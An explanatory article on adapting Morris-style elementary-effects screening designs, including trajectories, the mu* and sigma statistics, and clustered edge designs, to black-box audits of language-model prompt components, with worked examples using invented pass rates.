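# Morris-style screening designs for black-box audits: finding which inputs are negligible, additive or interacting with few queries

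## What does a screening audit of a black-box model ask?

In a screening audit of an AI model, the auditor roughly sorts the inputs a user can change in a query into three groups: those that make no difference worth reporting, those that shift the model's output by the same amount whatever else the query contains, and those whose effect depends on the rest of the query. The auditor works only from queries and the model's answers.

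The idea comes from computer simulation. Programs that simulate a river, a reactor or a growing crop may have dozens of inputs and take hours to run once. *Factorial Sampling Plans for Preliminary Computational Experiments*, published by the statistician Max Morris in 1991, proposed a way to find the inputs that matter with few runs. His method is now the most widely used of its kind, according to *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026), which discusses trust in simulations. *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice* (2025) applied it to a model of material strength using 44 runs. Morris designed the method for deterministic programs, which always return the same output for the same inputs. A deployed language model often gives different answers to identical queries, and many of its inputs are pieces of text, so the method must be adapted.

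### The auditor's position

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, use "audit" to mean a systematic evaluation of a system, often against criteria fixed in advance. They argue that auditors should get at least black-box access, meaning that they can send queries of their choice and observe the responses without seeing the model's weights or code. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that this is too little, partly because a model accepts far more inputs than anyone can try, so the findings depend on what the auditor thought of testing. Screening has the same weakness because it gives no information about inputs left off the list of those to test.

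Suppose a company uses a language model to answer customers' questions, and an auditor wants to know what changes the share of correct answers. An *input* is anything the auditor can set in a query, and this auditor has listed twenty. A few are numeric, such as the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words. Most are *prompt components*, pieces of text that are present or absent, such as a worked example, a sentence giving the model a role, or an instruction to check the answer.

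A *run* is one setting of all twenty inputs, and a *call* is one request to the model. One run may use many calls. Xie, Lekivetz and Deng (2026), in *TCARD*, screened fifteen prompt components for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, on school mathematics. In each run, they tried one combination of components on the same 200 problems and recorded the percentage the model got right. A plan of 21 runs therefore took 4,200 calls.

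Individual calls are cheap. *AgentProv* (2026), which tells models apart by the tools they choose, uses 1,000 queries per audited endpoint, for well under a dollar in total. But a full audit with *CAFÉ* (2025), which tests whether a developer has removed specified information from a model, takes between 6,240 and 31,200 queries. Providers also limit how fast an outsider may send requests, and *Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues, 2026) lists data-protection law as another obstacle. Its example query budget is 1,000 calls, enough for five of the runs in the mathematics study.

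### Effects, backgrounds and interactions

Here we vary two of the twenty inputs (a worked example and an instruction to reason step by step) and hold the other eighteen fixed. The pass rates below are invented.

| | No step-by-step instruction | Step-by-step instruction |
|---|---|---|
| **No worked example** | 60% | 70% |
| **Worked example** | 72% | 62% |

Each component helps alone. Together they leave the model barely better than it was with neither.

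The *background* of a change to one input is the setting of all the other inputs. Adding the worked example raises the pass rate by 12 points without the instruction and lowers it by 8 points with it. The *main effect* of an input is its average effect over backgrounds. For the worked example, this is (12 − 8)/2 = +2 points. For the instruction, it is (10 − 10)/2 = 0, even though adding the instruction changes the pass rate by 10 points in either background.

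These averages give both backgrounds equal weight. An auditor who knows that 90% of the company's real prompts contain the instruction might weight the backgrounds to match, which would make the main effect of the worked example 0.1 × 12 − 0.9 × 8 = −6 points. A main effect therefore depends on the distribution of backgrounds, called the *reference distribution*, and can change sign when that distribution changes.

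An *interaction* is a dependence of one input's effect on the settings of other inputs. A function without interactions is *additive*, which means that one can write it as a constant plus a separate term for each input:

f(x₁, …, x_d) = c + g₁(x₁) + … + g_d(x_d)

Here d is the number of inputs and f the output of a run. If the invented pass rates were additive, the prompt with both components would reach 60 + 12 + 10 = 82%. It reaches 62%. The shortfall of 20 points is the *mixed difference* of the two components in this background:

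f(both) − f(first only) − f(second only) + f(neither) = 62 − 72 − 70 + 60 = −20

Two inputs do not interact if their mixed difference is zero in every background. Statisticians often halve this difference, as Woods and Lewis (2015) do in *Design of Experiments for Screening*, but halving it doesn't change whether it is zero.

Something close to the invented pattern occurs in practice. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025), in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, sent models the same prompt twice over in a single query. When the models answered without reasoning, repetition gave a significant gain in 47 of 70 pairings of a model with a benchmark and a significant loss in none. When the prompt also asked for step-by-step thinking, repetition gained in 5 of 28 pairings, lost in one and made no significant difference in the rest. The likely reason is that a model asked to reason often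 begins by restating the question, which does the work of the repetition. (The 28 pairings cover fewer benchmarks than the 70, so the two counts are not an exact two-by-two table, and the tests date from February and March 2025.)

Other components hardly interact, at least on average. *Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?* (Huang, 2026) added written guidance to prompts for 56 data-science tasks and switched two sections of that guidance, the worked examples and the reference notes, on and off independently. All four versions passed between 67.3% and 68.5% of the time. Because these rates span only 1.2 points, their mixed difference cannot exceed 2.4 points. An auditor would lose little by treating the two sections as additive, or by ignoring them, but would have to run the combinations to find this out.

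### Why the obvious plans fail

The plan that uses the fewest runs is to run a baseline prompt, then change each input once, restoring it before changing the next. With 20 inputs, this takes 21 runs. *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* (Saltelli and Annoni, 2010) reports that testing one factor at a time is the most popular practice in sensitivity analysis, the study of how a model's output depends on its inputs.

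The plan leads to a wrong conclusion about the table above whichever baseline the auditor picks. An auditor who starts from the bare prompt observes 60%, then 72% with only the worked example and 70% with only the instruction. This auditor concludes that both components help and expects a prompt with both to do better still, but its pass rate is 62%. An auditor who starts from the full prompt observes 62%, then 70% without the worked example and 72% without the instruction. This auditor concludes that both components do harm and recommends removing them, which lowers the pass rate to 60%. Both auditors measured each component's effect with the other component held fixed, and wrongly assumed that the effect would be the same if the other component changed.

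More one-at-a-time runs would not reveal interactions. With twenty components and an empty baseline, no run contains two components, so the 21 outputs are compatible with any values of the 190 pairwise interactions. If the possible settings of ten numeric inputs form a cube with the baseline at its center, the points of a one-at-a-time plan all lie inside the largest ball that fits in the cube, which leaves about 99.75% of the volume unexplored (Saltelli 2016). The practice persists, and Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2019), in *Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false*, found that 42% of the highly cited papers they reviewed failed to explore the space of inputs properly.

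The single-baseline plan is enough if the function is additive, because every background then gives the same effects. Its only flaw is that it doesn't check for additivity, and it is still useful as a pilot. Xie and colleagues used such a plan with one bare prompt and fifteen prompts of one component each, running each prompt on 50 problems. The 800 calls gave them a rough idea of how large the effects were, which they used to tune the design of the main experiment.

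At the other extreme, an auditor could run every combination. This reveals every interaction and is feasible for a handful of inputs. Five on/off changes, for example, give 32 combinations. Even so, *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026), which studies five changes to the way small language models are built, covers only a balanced half of the 32, which makes some effects indistinguishable from one another. With two settings each, d inputs have 2^d combinations, so 20 inputs need 1,048,576 runs. At 200 calls a run, the audit would need about 210 million calls. These would take eight months at ten calls a second and cost about $210,000 at a dollar per thousand calls.

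Most of that money would go toward estimating interactions among three or more inputs. The million outputs could be used to estimate more than a million of these, but only 20 main effects and 190 pairwise interactions. Woods and Lewis call such designs wasteful, because experience with physical experiments suggests that main effects and pairwise interactions usually matter most. It is less clear how far this experience extends to software. Sanchez, comparing traditional experiments with simulation models, lists substantial higher-order interactions as a characteristic of simulation models.

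### What the three classes are for

A screening audit tries to learn something about interactions using a number of runs closer to 21 than to a million. It does this by sorting each input into one of three classes (negligible, additive or interacting) instead of recovering the full function. The classes are useful because each permits a different next step.

A *negligible* input changes the output by less than the auditor cares about, whatever the settings of the other inputs. The auditor can fix it at a convenient setting and make no more calls to test it. Fixing an input that has two settings halves the number of combinations left. Iooss and Lemaître (2014), in *A review on global sensitivity analysis methods*, give an example using a small model of river flooding with eight inputs. After 45 model runs using Morris's method, they concluded that the length of the river stretch, its width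 and its upstream level had no influence on either of the model's two outputs, so they fixed these three inputs and continued with the other five.

An *additive* input changes the output by the same amount in every background, so one number fully describes its effect. (A numeric input with a constant slope is usually called *linear*.) For example, if a sentence giving the model a role is additive and lowers accuracy by two points in one prompt, it lowers accuracy by two points in every prompt on the auditor's list of possibilities.

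The third class holds the *interacting* inputs, together with numeric inputs whose effect is *nonlinear*, meaning that a step from 1 to 2 has a different effect from a step from 8 to 9. A single number is misleading for these inputs. In the invented table, the worked example adds two points on average, but it does not add two points in either background. The auditor has to study such inputs jointly with others, and screening makes this practical by keeping the group small. If twelve of the twenty inputs prove negligible, five additive and three interacting only with each other, then testing all combinations of the last three at two settings each takes eight runs.

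Many screening plans rank inputs by main effect, which is simpler. Woods and Lewis point out that this relies on a firm belief that only inputs with large main effects interact, and that evidence from industrial experiments contradicts this belief in some cases. In the invented table, the step-by-step instruction has a main effect of exactly zero, so a plan that used only main effects would discard it.

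Wrongly dropping an influential input is worse than wrongly keeping a negligible one, because the auditor never looks at a dropped input again. Keeping a negligible input wastes some calls in the follow-up, but the mistake will probably come to light there. For this reason, Woods and Lewis note, practitioners often care more about catching every active input than about avoiding false alarms.

An input's class also depends on which output is measured. In the flood model, every influential input had a nearly constant effect on the height of the overflow, but four of those inputs had strongly nonlinear or interacting effects on the cost of the dyke. An auditor who records both accuracy and refusal rate should expect a classification for each, and the two may differ.

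Screening sorts inputs into groups without measuring their importance precisely. A common precise measure is the Sobol' index, the share of the output's variance that comes from a given input or combination of inputs. Iooss and Lemaître say that estimating one input's index to within 10% usually takes about 10,000 evaluations, whereas they sorted all eight inputs of the flood model with 45. An audit can therefore use fewer evaluations by screening first and estimating Sobol' indices only for the inputs that remain.

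Screening measures an input's effect across many backgrounds drawn from a reference distribution, so it does not explain a single answer. Casper and colleagues describe laws and proposals under which a person affected by an automated decision may be owed an explanation of it, and they warn that explanations derived from queries alone are often unreliable. Such an explanation concerns one run, with every input set to that person's value. An input that changes almost nothing across the sampled backgrounds may still have decided the case of an applicant whose other details put them close to the decision threshold.

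## How does Morris's method sort inputs into three classes?

Morris kept the one-at-a-time plan but repeated it from several random starting points, so that each input changes under different settings of the other inputs. An input whose effect is close to zero every time is probably negligible. An input with the same sizeable effect every time is probably additive, and an input whose effect varies between starting points is nonlinear or interacting. In *Factorial Sampling Plans for Preliminary Computational Experiments*, Morris cited as an advantage that the method does not assume that few inputs matter, that the output only rises or only falls as an input grows, or that a simple polynomial approximates the model.

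### Building a trajectory

The auditor first rescales each numeric input to run from 0 to 1 and picks p equally spaced levels, such as 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 for p = 4. If the reference distribution makes some values more likely than others, the scale measures probability instead of distance. Campolongo, Cariboni and Saltelli (2007) do this in *An effective screening design for sensitivity analysis of large models*. They sample uniformly between 0 and 1, then convert each number to the input's actual distribution.

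Every change has the same size, Δ. Morris recommended an even p and Δ = p/(2(p − 1)), which is 2/3 when p = 4. Each of the four levels then has exactly one permitted move (0 to 2/3, 1/3 to 1, or the reverse), and the plan visits all levels equally often on average. With a step of 1/3, each middle level would have two permitted moves and each end level only one. According to R Documentation's *Morris's Elementary Effects Screening Method*, the manual page for one software version, the default step is a single level, which departs from Morris's recommendation, so users who want to follow it must set the step themselves.

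A *trajectory* starts from a random point on this grid. The auditor puts the d inputs in random order, changes the first by Δ and leaves it changed, then changes the second, and continues until every input has moved once. This takes d + 1 runs. Each pair of neighbouring runs differs in one input and yields one *elementary effect*:

EE_i(x) = [f(x + Δe_i) − f(x)] / Δ

Here x is the setting before the change, and e_i indicates that only input i changes. If the input decreased, the auditor divides by −Δ, so that the sign of the result always describes the effect of increasing the input.

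Suppose a model has three inputs and its output is f = 60 + 6x₁ + 9x₂ − 18x₂x₃, which the auditor doesn't know. The random draw gives the starting point (1/3, 0, 2/3) and the order x₂, x₁, x₃.

| Run | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Output | Change | Elementary effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 62 | | |
| 2 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 60 | x₂ up | −2 ÷ 2/3 = −3 |
| 3 | 1 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 64 | x₁ up | 4 ÷ 2/3 = 6 |
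| 4 | 1 | 2/3 | 0 | 72 | x₃ down | 8 ÷ (−2/3) = −12 |

The method saves runs because runs 2 and 3 each serve two inputs. Estimating r effects for each of d inputs would need 2dr runs if the auditor drew a separate pair for every effect, but r trajectories need only r(d + 1). For twenty inputs and ten trajectories, that is 210 runs instead of 400, and the saving approaches one half as the number of inputs grows. Clustered designs, the subject of the next section, reuse each output even more often.

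### From effects to classes

After r trajectories, the auditor has r elementary effects for each input and summarises them with three numbers:

μ = (1/r) Σ EE

μ* = (1/r) Σ |EE|

σ = √[ Σ (EE − μ)² / (r − 1) ]

These are the mean, the mean absolute value and the standard deviation. (Some sources, including Iooss and Lemaître, divide by r in the last formula, which makes σ 13% smaller when r = 4.) Three more trajectories for the example might give these effects:

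| Input | Trajectory 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | μ | μ* | σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| x₂ | −3 | 9 | −9 | 3 | 0 | 6 | 7.7 |
| x₃ | −12 | −6 | −6 | 0 | −6 | 6 | 4.9 |

The usual display is a scatter plot with one point per input, with μ* on the horizontal axis and σ on the vertical. Negligible inputs lie near the origin. Additive inputs lie to the right and close to the horizontal axis, like x₁. Nonlinear and interacting inputs lie higher up, like x₂ and x₃.

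Morris plotted μ on the horizontal axis, but positive and negative effects cancel in μ, as the row for x₂ shows. Increasing x₂ raises the output when x₃ is low and lowers it when x₃ is high, so a ranking by μ would put x₂ last, although changing it moves the output about as much as changing x₁. Morris therefore read μ and σ together, since an input with large effects in both directions has a large σ.

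Campolongo and colleagues found this awkward for models with many outputs, because the analyst has to compare a separate plot for each. They proposed μ*, in which effects of opposite sign cannot cancel. μ* drops the sign, but the same runs also give μ, and comparing the two recovers the sign information. For x₁ and x₃, the size of μ equals μ*, so all of each input's observed nonzero effects had the same direction. For x₂, μ is far below μ*, so the direction depends on the background.

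They tried μ* on a model of how a sulphur gas from the oceans reacts in the atmosphere, with 56 inputs and five outputs. Ten trajectories took 570 runs of one to five minutes each. A separate variance-based analysis then showed that the 14 inputs with the lowest overall rank together accounted for less than 1% of the variance of every output. This is good evidence that μ* can find negligible inputs, but it doesn't show whether the method can separate additive inputs from interacting ones, which also requires σ.

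Using absolute values also lets the auditor change several inputs at once as a group. A trajectory through g groups then takes only g + 1 runs, but the results are coarser. In one test by Campolongo and colleagues, each of three groups mixed important and unimportant inputs. Ten trajectories gave group values of 8.1, 7.1 and 6.4, while the exact shares of variance involving each group were 0.44, 0.39 and 0.43. The method correctly showed that the groups were similar in importance but put the second and third in the wrong order.

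### Curvature and interaction look the same

A large σ means that an input's effect varies, but the variation could depend on the input's own value or on other inputs. If input A enters the output as 18x², with no interaction, its elementary effect on the four-level grid is 12 when it moves between 0 and 2/3, and 24 when it moves between 1/3 and 1. Input B could instead have a linear effect whose slope is 12 when another input is in the lower half of its range and 24 when that input is in the upper half. Both inputs produce the values 12 and 24 equally often, so they have the same μ, μ* and σ. Woods and Lewis also note that these statistics cannot distinguish nonlinear effects from interactions.

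The individual effects contain more information than their standard deviation. In *One-at-a-Time Designs for Estimating Elementary Effects of Simulator Experiments*, Sun, Santner and Dean (2013) plot each effect against the starting value of its own input and against the values of the other inputs. In a six-input example with 15 trajectories, the effects of the fourth input rose with its own value, which indicates curvature. The effects of the fifth input rose with the value of the sixth, which indicates an interaction. They found such plots less informative with only four trajectories.

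Systematically identifying which inputs interact with each other takes many more runs. *Application of sensitivity analysis in building energy simulations* (Garcia Sanchez, Lacarrière and colleagues, 2012) used an extension of Morris's method that estimates an effect for every pair of inputs. For twelve inputs and ten repetitions, it needed 5,760 runs, compared with 130 for the ordinary method.

### Where to draw the lines

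Most users classify inputs by eye. In the flood example from the previous section, Iooss and Lemaître called effects linear where σ was much smaller than μ*, and nonlinear or interacting where the two had the same order of magnitude. Woods and Lewis also judged by eye when they tested the method.

Garcia Sanchez and colleagues give explicit bands for the ratio σ/μ*:

| σ/μ* | Reading |
|---|---|
| below 0.1 | almost linear |
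| 0.1 to 0.5 | monotonic (the output only rises or only falls) |
| 0.5 to 1 | almost monotonic |
| above 1 | strongly nonlinear or interacting |

The two lower limits, 0.1 and 0.5, come from the normal distribution, in which 95% of values lie within 1.96 standard deviations of the mean. If σ is a tenth of the mean, 95% of the effects lie within about 20% of it. If σ is half the mean, 95% of the effects have the same sign. The limit of 1 comes from the pattern in their own results. Only the 0.1 limit bears on additivity, since an input with a ratio of 0.4 counts as monotonic even though its effects may range from a fifth of their mean to nearly twice it.

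These limits are less firm than they look, partly because the estimate of σ is uncertain when there are few trajectories. If the effects are normally distributed, its relative standard error with r trajectories is about 1/√(2(r − 1)), which is 41% for four trajectories and 24% for ten. An input with a measured ratio of 0.12 could easily have a true ratio below 0.1.

The class also depends on the scale of the output. Garcia Sanchez and colleagues simulated the heating of an apartment building. Heat from occupants had an almost linear effect on yearly energy use, but the effect fell outside the linear band when they divided energy use by the building's volume or took its logarithm. The effect of the thermostat setting was clearly nonlinear or interacting at first, but became closer to linear, with a ratio near 0.1, when they applied both transformations.

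Whether two inputs are additive or interacting can depend on the scale used to measure the error rate. Suppose each of two prompt components halves the error rate, from 40% to 20% with either one and to 10% with both. In percentage points, the mixed difference is 10 − 20 − 20 + 40 = 10, so the components interact. On a logarithmic scale, the mixed difference is zero because logarithms turn products into sums, so the components are additive. Both descriptions are correct, but the auditor should choose the scale before looking at the results.

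The input ranges also matter. When Garcia Sanchez and colleagues narrowed most ranges by a factor of about ten, almost every input moved into the linear band. Wall insulation had one of the most variable effects over the wide range, but almost no influence when its thickness varied only between 9 and 10 centimetres.

The cut-off for negligible inputs is easier to justify because μ* has the units of the output. With inputs scaled from 0 to 1, μ* estimates the average change in the output as an input crosses its range, so an auditor who doesn't care about changes below two percentage points can set the limit at 2. Applying this limit first is best because the ratio σ/μ* is meaningless when both numbers are tiny.

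### Morris's test function

Morris tested the method on an artificial function of twenty inputs whose true classes are known, and others have used it since:

y = β₀ + Σ β_i w_i + Σ β_ij w_i w_j + Σ β_ijl w_i w_j w_l + Σ β_ijls w_i w_j w_l w_s

For most inputs, w is the input rescaled to run from −1 to 1, or w = 2(x − 1/2). For inputs 3, 5 and 7 it is w = 2(1.1x/(x + 0.1) − 1/2), which climbs steeply near zero and then flattens. The large coefficients are these:

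| Terms | Coefficient | Inputs involved |
|---|---|---|
| Single inputs | +20 | 1 to 10 |
| Pairs | −15 | 1 to 6 |
| Triples | −10 | 1 to 5 |
| Sets of four | +5 | 1 to 4 |

The remaining coefficients for single inputs and pairs are random draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and all others are zero. Inputs 11 to 20 are therefore negligible, and inputs 8 to 10 are essentially linear. Inputs 1 to 7 belong to the third class. Inputs 1, 2, 4 and 6 interact, input 7 has a curved effect, and inputs 3 and 5 have curved effects and also interact.

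The function is a useful check on the bands above. Because w rises by 2 as x goes from 0 to 1, a coefficient of 20 gives inputs 8 to 10 a μ* of about 40. The small random pair terms give them a σ of about 6.6 for typical draws. The ratio is roughly 0.17, so all three inputs would fail the 0.1 limit, although Morris built them to be linear. Inputs 11 to 20 have about the same σ, but their μ* is only 5 or 6. Their ratio exceeds 1, so an auditor who used only the ratio would call them strongly interacting.

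The classes are easier to see on the plot. Morris used four trajectories, or 84 runs. Sun and colleagues repeated the exercise with a variant of the design. They report that the plots differ between random draws but always separate inputs 1 to 10 from the rest and show inputs 8 to 10 as linear. Woods and Lewis also found all ten active inputs with 84 runs and flagged no inactive ones, but they missed inputs 3 and 7 when they used two trajectories.

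Campolongo and colleagues used the function to compare how well μ and μ* match the total Sobol' index, which is the share of the output's variance that involves an input, alone or in combination with others. With 210 runs, μ* was roughly proportional to the index they had estimated from 21,504 runs, while μ matched it less closely.

Half the inputs in this function are active and their effects are large, which makes them easy to find. Woods and Lewis also tried a function with six active inputs out of twenty, most of them weak. Morris's method found three of the six with 42 runs, five with 84, and still only five with 210. The input it missed had a small, constant effect, which is hard to distinguish from no effect on a plot scaled to fit the strongest inputs.

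### How active inputs escape notice

Input 7 of the test function shows how an input with a curved effect can look linear or weak. On a four-level grid, its elementary effect is about 57 when it moves between 0 and 2/3, and about 9 when it moves between 1/3 and 1. With two trajectories, there is a one-in-two chance that both use the same pair of levels. The two effects are then nearly equal, so σ is small and the input looks linear. In half of those cases both effects are about 9, so the input also looks much weaker than it is. With four trajectories, the chance that all of them use the same pair falls to one in eight.

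Interactions can go unnoticed in the same way. Suppose an input's effect changes only when a second input is at the highest of its four levels, which happens in a quarter of backgrounds. Four trajectories all miss these backgrounds 32% of the time, and ten trajectories miss them 6% of the time. The auditor will then classify the input as additive if its effect elsewhere is a nonzero constant, or as negligible if its effect elsewhere is zero. If the effect changes in only one background in twenty, ten trajectories miss the change 60% of the time.

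When the output is deterministic, a small sample can easily make an interacting input look additive, but no sample can make an additive input look interacting, because an additive input has the same effect in every background. A σ near zero is therefore weaker evidence of additivity than a large σ is of interaction.

Adding trajectories does not correct errors caused by the choice of step. Sun and colleagues warn that a fixed step can mislead when it matches the period of the function. If the output repeats every 2/3 along some input, each step of 2/3 returns it to the same value, and the input appears to have no effect.

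### How many trajectories, and how many levels

Recommendations for r vary. MOGP Emulator's *Procedure*, a software guide, notes that Morris used three or four trajectories and that later work mentions 10 to 50. It advises against fewer than ten for models with more than about ten inputs. Iooss and Lemaître cite a range of 4 to 10, and a manual from CEA, the French atomic energy commission, gives 5 to 10 as usual practice. For twenty inputs, 4, 10 and 50 trajectories take 84, 210 and 1,050 runs. At 200 calls per run, as in the study of prompts for school mathematics, they would take 16,800, 42,000 and 210,000 calls.

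The standard error of μ is σ/√r, so the auditor needs four times as many runs to halve it. In the worked example, the average effect of x₃ over the whole grid is −9, but the four trajectories gave −6. Additive inputs need few trajectories because their σ is close to zero, so the extra runs are needed for inputs whose effects vary.

The number of levels should suit the number of trajectories. With Morris's step, p levels give p/2 pairs along each input. Four levels give two pairs, the minimum for detecting curvature. Ten levels, which Garcia Sanchez and colleagues used, give five pairs, so four trajectories would leave at least one untested.

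Random trajectories can also bunch together and leave parts of the input space unexplored. Campolongo and colleagues therefore generate 500 to 1,000 candidate trajectories and keep the ten or so that lie farthest apart, measuring the distance between two trajectories as the sum of the distances between all their points. They recommend this selection in every case, and it uses no model runs. There are about 2.5 × 10²⁰ ways to choose 10 trajectories from 500, so the search has to be approximate at that size, although they describe comparing every combination.

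Spreading out the trajectories is of doubtful benefit. Sun and colleagues compared several ways of doing so with random selection on a six-input function, using four trajectories each time. Random selection gave widely varying values of μ, but spreading the trajectories did little to improve the estimates and tended to make them too large. They also found that selecting trajectories by distance sometimes gives visibly bunched ones, since a few large distances can outweigh many small ones. They did not settle how spreading affects σ, which matters more for telling additive inputs from interacting ones. An auditor with few queries loses little by drawing trajectories at random.

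Because the trajectories are independent, the auditor can also replace one that contains a failed run and keep the rest. But if the auditor later drops an input and reuses the old runs to study the others, each trajectory loses one distinct point for every input dropped, because the two runs that differed only in that input now have the same settings for the remaining inputs.

### Spending runs only on undecided inputs

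The basic method computes the same number of effects for every input, though some inputs need fewer. Two unequal effects are enough to show that an input of a deterministic model is not additive, whereas any number of equal effects leaves some doubt. Woods and Lewis describe a sequential version by Boukouvalas, Gosling and Maruri-Aguilar that uses this difference to save runs. The auditor recalculates σ after each trajectory and stops changing an input once its σ passes a threshold, which shortens every later trajectory by one run. The threshold comes from experts' judgement or earlier knowledge of how far each input departs from linearity, so it is no less arbitrary than the bands for σ/μ*.

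Suppose seven of twenty inputs pass the threshold after three of ten planned trajectories. The first three trajectories take 63 runs and the remaining seven trajectories take 14 runs each, for a total of 161 runs instead of 210. At each new start, the auditor should still draw random settings for the seven inputs that passed, so that the other thirteen are tested against varied backgrounds.

*Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* describes a variant by Sohier and colleagues that takes additional samples only for inputs with low estimated influence, which lowers the risk of discarding one that matters. An auditor can combine the two ideas by using the 49 runs saved above on the inputs that look negligible. A trajectory through only m inputs takes m + 1 runs, so if ten of the remaining thirteen inputs look negligible, 49 runs are enough for four more trajectories through those ten. Each of these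 inputs would then have 14 effects instead of 10, and the chance of overlooking an effect that appears in a quarter of backgrounds would fall from 6% to 2%.

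## Can clustered designs do this with fewer queries and name the pairs that interact?

A trajectory uses most of its outputs twice, once for the input that has just changed and once for the next. If each output were used in three or four elementary effects, the auditor could get the same number of effects from fewer runs. Morris proposed such plans, called *clustered designs*, alongside his trajectories in 1991. In a test on his twenty-input function, one such design cut the runs by 42%, but the effects from a cluster are so similar that they do little to help sort the inputs. Some clustered designs also measure the interaction of particular pairs of inputs, which no single trajectory can do.

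### Runs as corners, effects as edges

If each input has two settings, 0 and 1, a run is a string of zeros and ones, such as 0100 for a prompt that contains only the second of four components. The sixteen strings are the corners of a four-dimensional cube, or *hypercube*. An edge joins any two runs that differ in only one input, and the difference between their outputs is an elementary effect of that input. For a numeric input, 0 and 1 stand for its values before and after a step of Δ. The hypercube is then a small box in the input space, and the auditor draws a new one at random for each repetition.

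In this picture, a trajectory is a path with d edges and d + 1 corners. The hypercube for four inputs has 16 corners and 32 edges, so a well-chosen set of corners can have more edges than a path with the same number of corners.

*Equitable (d, m)-edge designs* (Fédou and Rendas, 2013) gives an example with four inputs and seven runs. The pass rates below are invented and continue the earlier example. Input 1 is the worked example, input 2 is the step-by-step instruction, input 3 is a sentence giving the model a role, and input 4 is a formatting rule.

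| Run | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| 0000 | 60% |
| 1000 | 72% |
| 0100 | 70% |
| 1100 | 62% |
| 1110 | 65% |
| 1101 | 60% |
| 1111 | 63% |

These seven runs contain two edges for every input:

| Input | One effect | Other effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1000 − 0000 = +12 | 1100 − 0100 = −8 |
| 2 | 0100 − 0000 = +10 | 1100 − 1000 = −10 |
| 3 | 1110 − 1100 = +3 | 1111 − 1101 = +3 |
| 4 | 1101 − 1100 = −2 | 1111 − 1110 = −2 |

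Two trajectories would also give eight effects but take ten runs. Fewer runs are needed here mostly because the output of run 1100 is used in four effects, one for each input.

The seven corners form two squares that meet at 1100. In a square, two inputs take all four combinations of their settings while the others stay fixed, as a mixed difference requires. The mixed difference is −20 for inputs 1 and 2, as before, and 63 − 65 − 60 + 62 = 0 for inputs 3 and 4. The design contains no square for the other four pairs, and a trajectory contains none for any pair. For example, the role sentence added three points both times, but the worked example and the instruction were always present, so the auditor doesn't know whether it would add three points without them.

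### Building larger clusters

Woods and Lewis break a plan for elementary effects into three choices: the starting points, the set of runs around each starting point, and the step size. Clustered designs change only the set of runs.

*OAT designs for mixed effects* (Fédou, Menez and colleagues, 2012) describes Morris's recipe. The auditor divides the inputs into t blocks of q inputs each and decides how many inputs in a block may be on at once (for example one, two or all q). The auditor then takes each block in turn and runs every pattern with an allowed number of inputs on, keeping all earlier blocks fully on and all later blocks off. If a block has n patterns, the design takes tn + 1 runs, including the run with everything off. Two blocks of two inputs, with all three patterns (10, 01 and 11), give the 2 × 3 + 1 = 7 runs above.

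The choice of blocks matters a lot. If the auditor treats the same four inputs as one block and allows one, three or four of them to be on, the recipe gives ten runs and two effects per input. This is no better than two trajectories, and the design has no squares.

Fédou and Rendas point out several gaps in the recipe. The auditor can't directly set m, the number of effects per input, because it depends on the choice of patterns. Morris gave no rule for choosing them, and some values of m can't be obtained. Blocks of equal size don't exist when the number of inputs is prime. Some choices of patterns also yield more effects for some inputs than for others. Morris acknowledged that his designs might not use the fewest possible runs.

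To fill these gaps, they define a *(d, m)-edge equitable* design as a set of corners of the d-dimensional hypercube with exactly m edges along each direction. They show how to construct one for every number of inputs d and every m up to 2^(d−1). When m = 2^(d−1), the design is the whole hypercube.

The construction is recursive. For an even m, the auditor starts from a design that gives m/2 effects for each of d − 1 inputs and makes two copies of it. The new input is off in every run of the first copy. In the second copy, the new input is on and input 1 is flipped in every run. Each old input has m/2 edges in each copy, or m in total. The new input has an edge wherever both copies contain the same setting of the old inputs. Because input 1 is flipped in the second copy, these matches occur at both ends of every edge along input 1 in the original design. There are m/2 such edges, so the new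 input also has m edges.

For example, the runs 00, 10 and 01 give one effect for each of two inputs. The recursion extends them to 000, 100 and 010, and adds 101, 001 and 111. These six runs give two effects for each of three inputs, whereas two trajectories would need eight. When m is odd, the auditor combines a design for (m − 1)/2 effects with one for (m + 1)/2.

Fédou and Rendas then shrink the designs in two ways. They start the recursion from more compact designs for m = 2 and m = 3, and they bring back Morris's blocks but let the last block differ in size. They compare designs by Morris's measure of *economy*, the number of elementary effects per run:

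economy = md / number of runs

Separate pairs of runs have an economy of 1/2, and a trajectory has d/(d + 1), which is always below 1. The seven-run design reaches 8/7, or 1.14. For twenty inputs and four effects per input, the options compare as follows:

| Design | Runs | Economy |
|---|---|---|
| Four trajectories | 84 | 0.95 |
| Basic recursion | 76 | 1.05 |
| Recursion from compact designs | 60 | 1.33 |
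| Morris's recipe, five blocks of four | 56 | 1.43 |
| Compact designs in blocks | 49 | 1.63 |

(Fédou and Rendas attach the sizes 76, 60 and 49 to a different case, nineteen inputs with five effects each. Their own constructions give 88, 65 and 59 runs for that case, and 76, 60 and 49 for twenty inputs with four effects each.)

Economy keeps rising with m and reaches d/2 for the complete hypercube, but that design needs 2^d runs. Constructing the clusters is no longer an obstacle. *Generating and validating cluster sampling matrices for model-free factor screening* (Shi, Chen and Xie, 2024) describes a simpler method that produces any chosen number of effects per input for any number of inputs, and the code is online.

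### Why cheaper effects sorted the inputs no better

Fédou and Rendas tried the 49-run design on Morris's twenty-input function. Three random copies gave twelve effects per input in 147 runs, whereas twelve trajectories would have taken 252. In the trial they plot, the three classes are well separated overall, but input 3, whose effect is curved and interacting, lies close to the negligible inputs. They conclude that the greater efficiency does not improve classification with Morris's statistics. In their numerical studies, the test separated the classes less well as m increased.

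The effects in a cluster are correlated because they all come from the same small box. Fédou, Menez and colleagues (2013) suggest in *Revisiting Morris Method* that worry about this correlation is one reason clustered designs have attracted so little interest.

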